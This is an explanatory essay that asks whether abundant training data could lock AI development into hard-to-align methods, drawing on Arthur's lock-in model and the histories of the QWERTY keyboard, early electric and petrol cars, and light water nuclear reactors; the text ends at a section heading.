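# Could abundant training data lock AI development into approaches that are harder to align?

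## The question and the economics of lock-in

Technological lock-in occurs when each adopter prefers the leading technology because so many others have adopted it, even if another technology would have served all of them better. Economists have argued since the 1980s over whether keyboards, railway gauges, video recorders and nuclear reactors are examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be another. Most of today's AI systems get their abilities from enormous amounts of data, mainly text written by people. Where data is that plentiful, methods that rely on it do well and attract chips, skills and money. If those methods also produce systems that are hard to understand and steer, the world may end up committed to them even though it could have built something safer.

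This is a conjecture, and it only works if four separate claims are all true:

1. Abundant data favours certain approaches to building AI over others.
2. Those approaches produce systems that are harder to interpret or control than some alternative.
3. Their lead reinforces itself, so that leaving them becomes costly.
4. The alternative could have reached similar capability.

If any one of these claims is false, the worry changes or goes away. If the favoured systems are no harder to control than the alternative, being stuck with them does no harm and may even be lucky. If their lead does not reinforce itself, developers can switch whenever they see a reason to. If no alternative could have come close in capability, history has little to do with the problem, because people who want capable AI would have faced a hard trade-off anyway. The claim about data matters as well, because a field can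 also get stuck through fashion or funding, which would call for different remedies.

### The AI terms, and three comparisons

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units joined in layers. Each connection carries a number, and these numbers (a large system has billions) determine what the program does. They are set by a training procedure rather than written by engineers. The procedure usually starts with random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, called the training data. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text across a vast body of writing. Developers usually then add reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, a scoring procedure rates the result, and behaviour that scores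 well becomes more likely.

A paradigm is a family of AI methods that share a source of knowledge and a way of building systems. It is broader than an architecture, which is only the structure of one kind of model. A data-abundant paradigm gets its performance mainly from very large amounts of training data.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. Two other properties are relevant to alignment. Interpretability is how far people can work out from a system's internals what it computes and why. Controllability is how reliably people can direct, correct or stop it. The two often go together, but not always. A rider can steer a horse without understanding how its brain works, and a trader can read every line of a trading program and still fail to stop it in time.

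"Harder to interpret or control" means little without a system to compare against, and there are three obvious candidates. The first is hand-written rules, where programmers and experts state explicitly what the system knows. Anyone can check a single rule, but a hundred thousand interacting rules are hard to follow. The second is a different neural design, which also learns from data but connects its parts differently or does its intermediate work in another form. The third is learning from reward, starting with little human text, so that the system finds its own way to a high score.

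The answer could easily depend on which alternative language models are compared with. A large network trained on text is plainly less readable than a short list of rules. But it may well have an advantage over a system that learned only from reward, since it starts out with human language and concepts, in which case the abundance of text was lucky for alignment. To argue that AI development took a wrong turn, one therefore has to specify a better alternative as well as show that language models are opaque.

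### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The claim that a lead reinforces itself has the best-developed theory behind it. Its standard form comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. Some technologies become more attractive as more people use them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. The textbook case in economics is the opposite, diminishing returns. *Increasing Returns* gives Arthur's example of Norwegian hydropower, which becomes more expensive once the good dam sites are gone and so ends up sharing the market with oil. Puffert, an economic historian who has surveyed the field, separates two sources of increasing returns. Producers learn as they make more, which lowers cost or raises quality, and users gain from each other, as railways do when their neighbours lay track of the same width. AI has plausible counterparts to both, such as accumulated engineering experience,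 shared software, trained staff and the "hardware lottery", in which a method wins because it suits existing chips.

Alfred Marshall saw in 1890 that under such conditions one firm would probably take the whole market, but he could not determine which one. Arthur modeled the market as a process in which adopters choose one after another and chance affects the outcome. He set out the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983). Four leading journals rejected it over six years before it was published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989). Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts more than 13,000 citations of the published paper and credits it with showing that the old view that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions.

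In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Each must choose on arrival, because their old equipment has just worn out, and keeps that choice for good. Half are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. An adopter's benefit from a technology is a fixed amount, which depends on the adopter's type, plus a bonus that grows with the number of people who have already chosen that technology.

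Puffert gives a numerical version. With no previous adopters, an R-type gets a value of 10 from A and 8 from B, while an S-type gets 8 from A and 10 from B. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for the next adopter. At first, everyone chooses the technology they naturally prefer, so which one leads depends on who happens to arrive. An arriving S-type compares 8 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) with 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of B), and the sum for A is larger once A leads by more than 20. From then on S-types also choose A, so its lead can only grow and B gets no more adopters.

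In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an S-type adopter gets a fixed payoff of a from A or b from B, plus s for each past adoption of the technology it chooses. Both types of adopter therefore choose A once its lead exceeds (b − a)/s, and both choose B once its lead passes a matching threshold. Stronger natural preferences move the two thresholds further apart, while stronger increasing returns bring them closer together.

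Until the lead reaches one of these thresholds, each adoption is equally likely to raise or lower it by one. Mathematicians call this a random walk, and they call the thresholds absorbing barriers because the walk stops there. The lead is certain to reach one of them eventually, so one technology will take the market, but at the start each is equally likely to win. With Puffert's numbers, the contest lasts a little over four hundred adoptions on average, and a lead of just ten raises A's chance of winning to roughly three in four.

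Arthur contrasts this with constant or diminishing returns, where the same random arrivals average out and each technology ends up with half the market. Under increasing returns, the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as the merits of the options, which economists call path dependence. Even an observer who knows every preference and payoff cannot predict the winner. A modest tax or subsidy cannot dislodge the winner later, because the gap in payoffs keeps widening. Arthur gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers use both sides for a while, until one side gets ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road on the first morning, and then everyone settles on that side.

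Arthur deliberately left several things out of the model. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut prices to promote one of them. Adopters cannot wait, and they do not care what later adopters will do. In the 1989 article, Arthur found that rational forecasts of other people's choices may strengthen the tendency to lock in. However, the two technologies can go on sharing the market if the benefits of further use level off for each. Whether a data-abundant paradigm locks out its rivals therefore depends partly on whether more data, experience and tooling keep adding benefits.

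### What it costs to be the first to leave

With two types of adopter, neither technology is better for everyone, so it is hard to say that the market settled on the wrong one. Arthur also considered a case in which all adopters are alike and one technology would eventually serve all of them better. In a simplified version, let n be the number of past adoptions of a technology. The benefit of adopting technology A is 10 + 0.1n, and the benefit of adopting technology B is 8 + 0.2n. B starts out worse but improves twice as much with each adoption.

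| Past adoptions of the technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 60 | 16 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 28 |

The first newcomer gets 10 from A and 8 from B and picks A. The second gets 10.1 from A but still 8 from B, because nobody has used B yet. Every later newcomer picks A for the same reason, although B would be better after 20 adoptions. Chance plays no part in this, and everyone picks the option that gives them more at the time. After 100 adoptions of A, the next person can get 20 from A or 8 from B, so the first to switch loses 12. If the first hundred people had all chosen B, that person would get 28.

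The loss of 12 is one part of what economists call a switching cost. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995), a set of online notes on the subject, separates the expense of buying and learning something new from the loss of the benefits of belonging to the larger group. Of the 12, 10 is a loss of the second kind, the bonus that A's hundred past adopters have built up. The other 2 is the gap between the starting payoffs, which the first adopter of B would also have faced. New equipment and retraining would add to the 12.

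The cost of tipping the market to B depends heavily on timing. Suppose a sponsor acts at the start. The first adopter needs a subsidy of 2 to make B as good as A, the next needs 1.8, and after ten adoptions B needs no more support, for a total cost of 11. If the sponsor waits until A has 100 adopters, the first switcher needs 12, the next 11.8, and the sponsor must pay sixty people before B matches A, for a total of 366. Arthur likewise concluded that a government can decide the outcome cheaply at the outset, but that small subsidies achieve nothing later on.

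The sponsor may still be right not to pay the 366, because newcomers who kept choosing A would keep improving it, and B starts far behind. If each person's payoff is fixed on the day of adoption, moving to B after 100 adoptions of A raises the total payoff for later adopters only if more than 241 are still to come. With fewer, staying with A is the right decision, even though starting with it was not. Most of the disagreement among economists about lock-in is over cases like this.

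### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) brought into economics. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's metal typebars hit the paper from below, out of the typist's sight, and tended to jam when they followed each other too quickly. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. Remington, the arms maker, took over production in 1873 and finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 of these machines in the United States, and rivals soon offered other keyboards. One of these, the "Ideal", had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. The industry nevertheless settled on QWERTY in the mid-1890s, when better mechanisms had already removed the original reason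 for it.

David's explanation centers on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to the Remington keyboard from the beginning. A typewriter's value then depended on typists who had memorized its layout. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could find QWERTY typists, and people learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. Retraining a typist was expensive, whereas a manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David attributed the outcome to technical interrelatedness, economies of scale, and investments that are hard to reverse. He concluded that competition had driven the industry too early into "standardization on the wrong system".

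The word "wrong" rested on a comparison with a rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey developed in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work. If that was right, people had missed out on easy savings for decades.

*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, concluded that QWERTY is about as good a design as any alternative. They retold the story for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). After trying many libraries, they got a copy of the Navy study from an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts. In the experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75 percent, while 18 typists who took further QWERTY training gained 28 percent. But the Navy compared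 the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. They also found a report that the experiment was run by Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard.

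A later government test favored QWERTY. In the 1950s Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, retrained ten government typists on Dvorak. They needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed. Strong then continued their training alongside that of ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. He advised the government to spend its money on more QWERTY practice. This is the most useful typing experiment in the dispute because it copies the decision a real employer faces and gives both groups the same extra training.

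Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the popular story that QWERTY won through a single typing contest in Cincinnati in 1888. Contests were common, and other keyboards did well in them. In Brooklyn in February 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout.

Puffert, who had been David's research assistant on the original article, thinks each side is partly right. Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the mechanism David proposed, which was that schools and manuals taught QWERTY typing early on. They argued that makers of other keyboards could have offered lessons too, but gave no evidence that any did during the critical years. But their claim that switching today would cost more than it would gain appears to hold. The remaining gap between the layouts is small. Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage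 at 2 to 6 percent at most, and Puffert reports an estimate of about 10 percent from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) read some six hundred documents from the inventors' circle and argue that Sholes deliberately solved the jamming problem by putting letters that rarely follow each other in English on neighbouring typebars. In a Mark Twain book of about 145,000 words, letters on neighbouring typebars follow each other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout on the same machine. This is a good argument against calling the layout an accident. It is a weaker argument against lock-in, because David also traced QWERTY to the jamming problem and wanted to explain why the layout outlived it.

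So QWERTY is a reasonable example of path dependence, but it is poor evidence that markets get stuck with bad technology, because the claim that it was an expensive mistake is the weakest part of the story.

### Three degrees of path dependence

The keyboard dispute led Liebowitz and Margolis to argue more generally, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), that people give "path dependence" three different meanings and then use the plausibility of the mild ones to support the strong one.

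First-degree path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, somebody who once parted their hair on the left may do so for life. In second-degree path dependence, the choice was correct on the information available at the time but turns out to be inferior, and people regret the result and find it costly to change. In third-degree path dependence, the outcome is inferior and people have, or once had, a feasible way to recognise and reach a better one, but did not take it. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an error remediable, a term they take from the economist Oliver Williamson, and count only remediable errors as market failures.

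An alternative is feasible in their sense only if its gains exceed the cost of getting everybody to move. They also doubt that remediable errors survive for long. In the example with technologies A and B, if everybody knows the payoffs and expects many adopters, everybody can choose B. If nobody knows the payoffs, the error is second-degree. For a third-degree error, someone has to know that B is better and yet fail to profit from that knowledge. They could profit, for instance, by buying the rights to B, paying the first adopters and recovering the money later. A sponsor who can win the market for 11 has a strong incentive to try.

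How well that carries over to AI depends a good deal on ownership. Researchers publish many AI methods openly, so if a company spends heavily to mature an unpopular one, the benefits may go to its competitors. This is close to Arthur's assumption that nobody owns the technologies. But a few very large companies could capture enough of the gain to make the investment worthwhile.

Defenders of path dependence reply that remediability is the wrong test. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, judged the three-part scheme to be of limited use for studying history and misleading about policy. Puffert points out that most of the cases that interest economists involve poor foresight, so the losses were not remediable, but they were still real. His strongest example is the small coal wagon that British railways kept until the middle of the twentieth century. He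 reports estimates by the historian Peter Scott that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries owned many of the wagons, the law obliged railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the savings came only once most of the old wagons were gone. Nationalisation after the Second World War removed the obstacle, and the wagons disappeared soon after. Puffert is not sure that even this case meets the third-degree standard, because nobody has worked out whether changing the law earlier would have been worthwhile.

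On the alignment question, both sides are partly right. A dangerous technology is no less dangerous because its builders could not have known better, so second-degree errors deserve attention. But the distinction still affects what should be done. If nobody can yet tell which approach is safer, it makes sense to keep developing several and delay commitment. The economist Robin Cowan's account of learning about payoffs, in which each trial of a technology also reveals how good it is, fits that situation. If developers know of a safer approach and pass it over, the problem is incentives.

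Incentives can also go wrong without any lock-in. The payoffs in Arthur's model are what the adopter receives. A company that builds an AI system which is hard to control may not bear most of the resulting harm, so it could choose that system even if leaving were free. Economists call this an externality and usually address it with liability and regulation. Liebowitz and Margolis define their third degree in terms of benefits to society as a whole, so a known and avoidable harm to outsiders would count. But an externality alone is not enough for the conjecture about data, which requires that the cost of changing course rise as adoption grows.

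### Telling lock-in from merit

Market share alone doesn't show whether a dominant technology has locked out its rivals or is simply better. Galbraith and Kay report three conditions that political scientists use to identify real path dependence: a theoretical reason for the early state to last, signs that it still matters after a long time, and an equilibrium that the system's own workings maintain. These conditions are sensible, but they don't establish whether the dominant technology was better than its rivals.

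It is easier to tell whether history or merit decided a race between technologies if the race took place more than once. Railway gauges are good evidence for history's influence, because different regions settled on different widths and the gauge still changes at the border between France and Spain. Video recorders are evidence for merit. Sony's Betamax had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years, but when the rival VHS format went on sale there in 1977 with a longer playing time, it outsold Betamax within months. It later won in Europe and Japan too. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as proof that an early lead does not protect a product that consumers like less. Feedback also played some part, since Puffert cites research showing that manufacturers backed VHS partly because they saw others backing it. AI offers few separate races, because researchers around the world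 read the same papers and buy similar chips. Their agreement on an approach is therefore weaker evidence of its merit than it seems.

A sudden fall in switching costs is another natural test. Computer users can change their keyboard layout for free, and hardly any choose Dvorak. This is only weak evidence in QWERTY's favour, because they would still have to relearn how to type.

Direct comparison is better, provided both technologies have had similar investment. Strong's experiment came close to this with typists. The equivalent in AI would be to compare two approaches given the same computing power, data and engineering time. Even this can mislead at small scale. In the example above, when both technologies have the same number of adoptions, B does worse than A up to 20 adoptions and better after that, so a researcher who stopped at ten would report that A is superior. Researchers therefore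 need to measure how quickly each approach improves with further effort, as well as how well it performs now. To test the conjecture about alignment, they also need to compare how well people can understand and control each system, since an alternative may lose its safety advantage as it catches up in capability.

Records from the time of the choice matter for remediability because they can show whether anybody knew of a better option, what it would have cost, and why people passed it over.

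The claim that the alternative could have reached similar capability is the hardest to test. Liebowitz and Margolis call arguments of this type "hypothetical path dependence" and give the example of early cars, where electric ones might be better than petrol ones by now if engineers had spent the century on batteries. They object that nobody can refute this, because nobody can know what the missing research would have found. The objection is fair, and it also applies to AI methods that lost their funding decades ago. But nobody can show that the missing research would have found nothing, either. Researchers can still look for indirect evidence, such as how fast the alternative was improving while people still worked on it, whether it ran into an obstacle that more money would not have overcome, and how it performs now in the areas where somebody kept investing.

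## Petrol and electric cars

Liebowitz and Margolis used the electric car as their example of an argument that nobody can refute. Since then, economic historians have found a way to test part of the argument, and drivers in much of the world have begun to switch to electric cars. The case is also useful because electric cars were a serious option at the start. In 1900, American factories built more of them than petrol cars.

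### How petrol won

The US census of that year counted 1,681 new steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 cars with internal combustion engines. *Car Wars* (Rhodes, 2014) describes what each was like to own. Engineers had decades of experience with steam from trains and ships. Electric cars were clean, quiet and easy to start. Petrol cars were noisy and smelly, and the driver had to start them with a hand crank, which was hard work and could be dangerous.

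Petrol had nevertheless moved ahead by 1902. Two years later Olds Motor Works built more than 5,000 cheap petrol cars, more than all the makers of steam and electric cars combined. Ford started selling the Model T in 1908 for about $850 and had cut the price to $600 by 1912. That year Cadillac introduced an electric starter to replace the crank. Electric cars lasted longer than steam cars because they suited short trips in cities, but American makers had largely given them up by the end of the First World War.

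The traditional explanation is that petrol cars were better at what buyers wanted. Early owners were mostly rich men who liked to tour the countryside, where they could not recharge a battery. Rhodes gives an electric car's usual range as 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads, followed by many hours of charging. Petrol was a cheap by-product of kerosene, and a national network already distributed both. On this view, the Model T gave petrol cars a clear advantage on price, and the starter removed the last reason to prefer an electric car.

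Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, supports this view by comparing countries. In the United States, Britain, France and Germany, most firms that started making cars between 1895 and 1904 chose petrol, from 68 percent in the United States to 91 percent in France. If chance had decided the matter, at least one country would probably have chosen differently. Foreman-Peck calculates that steam, with an even chance in each of four separate markets, would have lost all four only about 6 percent of the time. His case against steam is convincing. In an American trial in 1902, steam cars averaged 8.4 miles per gallon of fuel and petrol cars 16.1. Steam also lost despite an early lead, when the Locomobile, a steam car, had higher production than any petrol car.

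The argument works less well for electric cars. The four markets were not really separate, since American engineers read European journals and copied European cars. As late as 1905 Henry Ford was studying a part from a crashed French car to find out what steel it contained. Cheap electricity also seems to have helped electric car makers. In Foreman-Peck's figures, they were 13 percent of the new firms in Germany and 11 percent in the United States, where power was relatively cheap, but only 6 or 7 percent in Britain and France.

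Kirsch, in *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History*, puts more weight on business failures and expectations. He argues that nobody can judge which car was better without looking at the society that used it. The largest electric venture, the Electric Vehicle Company, planned 12,000 taxis, built about 2,000 and defaulted in 1907. Kirsch told Rhodes that its failure damaged the reputation of all electric cars, perhaps unfairly. He also thinks hopes of a better battery hurt sales. Thomas Edison announced in 1901 that he was close to a breakthrough, but his battery did not properly reach the market until 1909. Many people who might have bought an electric car in those years waited or bought a petrol car. Arthur's model does not include this kind of waiting.

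### What an earlier electricity grid might have changed

Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, used econometric models to estimate how local roads, petrol supply and electricity generation affected car producers' choice between electric and petrol. They combined local data on these conditions with a database of more than 36,000 passenger car models made in the United States between 1895 and 1942.

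The 1900 census valued the average electric car at $1,822 and the average petrol car at $938, but many electric cars were expensive models for wealthy buyers. When Taalbi and Nielsen controlled for performance and other features, the two types cost about the same, according to a magazine account of the study, Anthropocene's *Q* (2021). They also had similar ranges, which grew at about the same rate until the mid-1910s. In Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, Taalbi and Nielsen put the average electric range in the 1910s at about 90 miles, well above Rhodes's figure. Petrol cars were still more useful on long trips, because a driver could refill the tank in minutes.

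The local electricity supply strongly affected what producers built. Makers of electric cars tended to be in counties where power had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast. Paved roads helped too, since heavy batteries made the cars perform badly on rough ones. Outside the cities, electricity spread slowly because private utilities could not make money from households. Most American homes still had poor electricity or none in the early 1930s, and large federal loans for rural power came only with the New Deal. By then producers had long been committed to petrol, and they did not return to electric cars as the grid grew.

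Taalbi and Nielsen then used their models to simulate the grid spreading at a similar pace but 15 or 20 years earlier, so that the United States had its 1917 or 1922 level of electrification in 1902. They estimate that either head start would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in large cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports that with a 20-year head start electric cars might have reached a market share of 68–79 percent. Taalbi and Nielsen think the most plausible result is a mixed system, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside. Kirsch had suggested something similar.

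### How far to trust the simulation

The link between electricity and producers' choices is more reliable than the market share, but cities that got power early differed from other places in many ways. Foreman-Peck says makers of electric cars chose towns on plains, such as Cleveland and Chicago, because their cars climbed hills badly. Statistical controls can account for some of these differences, but probably not all.

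The simulation also assumes that relationships from the real United States would hold in a country with a far larger grid, where petrol companies might have responded by improving their cars faster or cutting prices. It is based on which models producers chose to build rather than on sales, and a single popular model such as the Model T could outsell hundreds of others. The range of 68–79 percent is therefore less precise than it looks.

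The simulation's twenty years of extra electrification is too large a change to count as one of the small accidents that tip the market in Arthur's model, and no car company in 1902 could have paid for it. If Taalbi and Nielsen are right, petrol won at first for an ordinary economic reason, because its supply network was ready before electricity's. Lock-in would explain only why producers stayed with petrol once electricity became widely available.

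Even that later period is hard to interpret, because increasing returns and a plain technical advantage would both have led producers to stay with petrol. By 1920 petrol cars were cheap and had electric starters, so a producer who stayed with petrol was choosing the better product of the day. The evidence suggests that electric cars were competitive in cities and that the slow spread of electricity probably lost them a large part of that market. It is much less likely that faster electrification would have led them to replace petrol everywhere. The outcome was also not a remediable error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, since buyers in 1902 had no reason to think about carbon dioxide and no cheap way to speed up electrification.

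### How the lock-in loosened

Cowan and Hulten (1996), in *Escaping Lock-in*, asked how the car industry might move away from petrol. Earlier work had looked mainly at feedback within a single industry, but Cowan and Hulten drew attention to feedback between industries. For example, as more people drove petrol cars, oil companies opened more filling stations and found cheaper ways to make petrol, which made petrol cars more attractive. Cowan and Hulten listed six ways out: a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, a technological breakthrough, a change in taste, the growth of niche markets, and new scientific results. They were pessimistic about a quick transition but thought that regulation could create enough niche markets to start a feedback loop in favour of electric cars.

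They were right to expect a slow start. General Motors began leasing an electric car, the EV1, to a few drivers in 1996, then found the experiment too expensive and scrapped the cars. The batteries that eventually changed the market drew heavily on work in other industries. Eisler (2021), in *Public policy industrial innovation and the zero emission vehicle*, describes an early case in which General Motors and Toyota wanted a battery that Ovonic had developed for consumer electronics. Adapting it to power a car was difficult, but the carmakers did not have to start from scratch.

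Advances from outside the car industry also decided the competition between batteries and fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen on board, according to Dugoua and Dumas (2024). Their paper, *Coordination dynamics between fuel cell and battery technologies*, used patents, supply-chain records and national policies to follow this competition. Carmakers concentrated on fuel cells at first and turned to batteries around 2008. Dugoua and Dumas found that national policies had little power to coordinate a global industry on one of the two technologies. Buyers of electronic gadgets had, in effect, paid part of the cost of making an immature technology competitive, which a sponsor had to pay on purpose in the example with technologies A and B.

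Governments had more influence on how quickly people bought the cars, through tax exemptions, subsidies, emission limits and support for chargers. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (Delacrétaz, Lanz and van Dijk, 2021) studied 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017 and found that early chargers raised the adoption of electric cars, by an amount that depended on how many chargers were already there. This is modern evidence for the mechanism that Taalbi and Nielsen propose for the 1900s. The mechanism is easier to test in the Norwegian case because chargers appeared at different times in different places.

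The third change was the arrival of a new producer country, China. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks energy markets, attributes China's lead to decades of industrial policy, innovation and large-scale production. Its report *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) puts Chinese production costs about 35 percent below those in advanced economies. Newcomers had less to lose from the change than carmakers that work mainly with combustion engines, which still sell 98 percent of combustion cars but only about 55 percent of electric ones.

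China's success with electric cars may bring a different kind of dependence. In *The Implications of Potential "Lock-In" in Markets for Renewable Energy*, Cowan and Kline (1996) warned that a strong home market could help one country's suppliers gain a self-reinforcing lead in a new technology. China now builds nearly three quarters of the world's electric cars.

### New sales and cars on the road

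Electric cars made up a quarter of new cars sold in 2025 but only about 5 percent of cars in use, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). These figures include plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine. Cars that run only on batteries made up about 65 percent of the electric cars sold.

| Place | Electric share of new cars, 2025 | Electric share of cars on the road |
|---|---|---|
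| World | 25% | about 5% |
| Europe | 28% | about 5% |
| China | almost 55% | about 13% |
| Norway | about 97% | more than a third |

The two shares differ so much because cars last a long time. Taalbi and Nielsen assume that it takes 20 years to replace the cars on the road, so about one in twenty is replaced each year. If a quarter of the replacements are electric, the electric share of all cars rises by little more than one percentage point a year. Even if every new car were electric from tomorrow, some petrol cars would still be in use two decades later. Petrol cars faced no such delay in 1900, when American factories built only a few thousand cars a year and most buyers had never owned one.

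The switch is still incomplete among new cars too. The IEA expects 29 percent of new cars sold in 2026 to be electric, and its projections based on existing and stated policies reach around 50 percent in 2035. In some places sales still depend on government support. The United States ended its tax credits for electric cars after September 2025, and sales in the last quarter were 45 percent lower than a year earlier, partly because some buyers had hurried to beat the deadline. In China, by contrast, nearly 70 percent of the battery cars sold in 2025 were cheaper than comparable combustion cars even before incentives. Once electric cars are cheaper, ordinary buyers have a reason to keep switching without government support.

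### Electricity, petrol and data

A complement is a product that makes another product more useful, as electricity did for the electric car. Companies built power stations for trams, factories and lighting, and where there was no power the electric car looked like a bad design. Data may affect AI paradigms in a similar way. People wrote the text on the web for one another, and its abundance makes systems that learn from text look good. Graphics processors, which companies first developed for video games, may be another such complement. Petrol is perhaps an even closer parallel to text than electricity is, because it began as a cheap by-product and already had a distribution network.

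This makes it harder to judge designs by their results. Comparing an electric car with a petrol car in 1905 also meant comparing two supply networks, and testing two AI methods on existing data has the same weakness. But an abundant resource does not help every design that can use it. The successful American steam cars also burned petrol, and they lost because they used about twice as much of it. If two AI methods learn from the same text and one loses, the abundance of text alone cannot be the reason.

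The analogy fails most clearly on durability, because AI developers replace their models within months, while cars take 20 years to wear out. Chips, data centres, software and engineers' skills last longer than models, so they are more likely to delay a switch. An alternative may also need years of development before anyone wants it, as batteries did.

Another difference is that governments knew what electric cars lacked and could measure their benefit. They could pay for chargers and limit the carbon dioxide a car emits. It is much less clear what resource a more controllable kind of AI lacks, or whether any resource would make it competitive. Regulators also have no measure of controllability as simple as grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, which makes it harder to reward a developer for switching.

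## Nuclear reactors cooled by ordinary water

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to the worry about AI than cars are, because nuclear engineers were concerned about accidents from the beginning and people still argue over whether the industry could have had a safer reactor than the one it settled on. The main study, *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990), argues that light water reactors took over the market because they got an early start in submarines, although other designs were probably better.

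### Three kinds of reactor

A reactor gets its heat from splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which split further atoms and keep the reaction going. Slow neutrons do this much better than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them down. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam. The main types of reactor differ mostly in their moderator and coolant. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power Reactors* describes these types in detail.

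| Type | Moderator | Coolant | Fuel | What holds the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | The same water | Enriched uranium | One thick steel vessel |
| Heavy water (Canada's Candu) | Heavy water in a large tank | Heavy water in tubes | Natural uranium | Several hundred tubes |
| Gas-graphite (Britain's AGR) | Graphite blocks | Carbon dioxide | Slightly enriched uranium | A concrete vessel with many steel cables |

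Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, which absorbs fewer neutrons. Ordinary water absorbs so many that the reaction needs enriched fuel, in which the easily split form of uranium makes up 3.5 to 5 percent instead of the natural 0.7 percent. Enriching uranium takes large and expensive plants, which the United States had already built to make bombs. Canada, Britain and France at first had no comparable supply of enriched uranium, and they worked on reactors that could burn natural uranium. Enriched uranium is therefore the closest parallel in this history to abundant training data.

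### How light water got ahead

According to Cowan, engineers were considering about 100 types of reactor in 1955 and were still considering about 12 in 1958. Nobody knew which would produce the cheapest power. A 1954 review by Theodore Stern estimated that boiling water reactors, a kind of light water reactor, would produce power at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour. Its other estimates were 6.5 mills for a fast breeder, which has no moderator and makes new fuel as it runs; 6.8 for a pressurized water reactor; and 10.3 for a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might fall within the margin of error.

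The US Navy needed a compact engine that could run under water for long periods, even if its power was not the cheapest. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the Navy's reactor programme, chose pressurized water before studies of the other options were complete. The Navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf*. According to John Lindberg in Nuclear Engineering International, the sodium-cooled reactor looked better on paper but proved less reliable, which made it easier to choose water.

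The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. In Cowan's account, American officials then feared losing a race in civilian nuclear power too, and speed became more important than finding the best design. The quickest route was to adapt a Navy reactor. Rickover's team had been working on one for an aircraft carrier, and when that project stalled they turned it into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government body responsible for reactors, had wanted to do more research first but was overruled.

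By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric, which had learned the technology through this work, had finished or begun eight light water power stations in the United States and Europe. Like the sponsor in the example with technologies A and B, they then paid to win early adopters. Under "turnkey" contracts they fixed the price of a station in advance and bore any extra cost. General Electric announced the Oyster Creek station in 1963, promising power at 4 mills, 60 percent below the Commission's figure of a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965.

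European countries also moved to light water reactors. The US government subsidised reactors there, but only types that had been through American tests, which ruled out France's gas-graphite design. When European countries began to give up their own designs, American utilities took this as further evidence that light water was good, and American orders in turn reassured the Europeans. Operating experience was limited. In 1968 the largest light water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

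Some of light water's advantage came from experience building plants. Cowan cites the economist Martin Zimmerman's estimate that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing a second cut it by another 4 percent. If that is right, the savings shrank quickly, and experience alone would probably not have kept rivals out for long. The subsidies and the shared belief that light water was the safe bet seem at least as important.

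### Cowan's case that other designs were better

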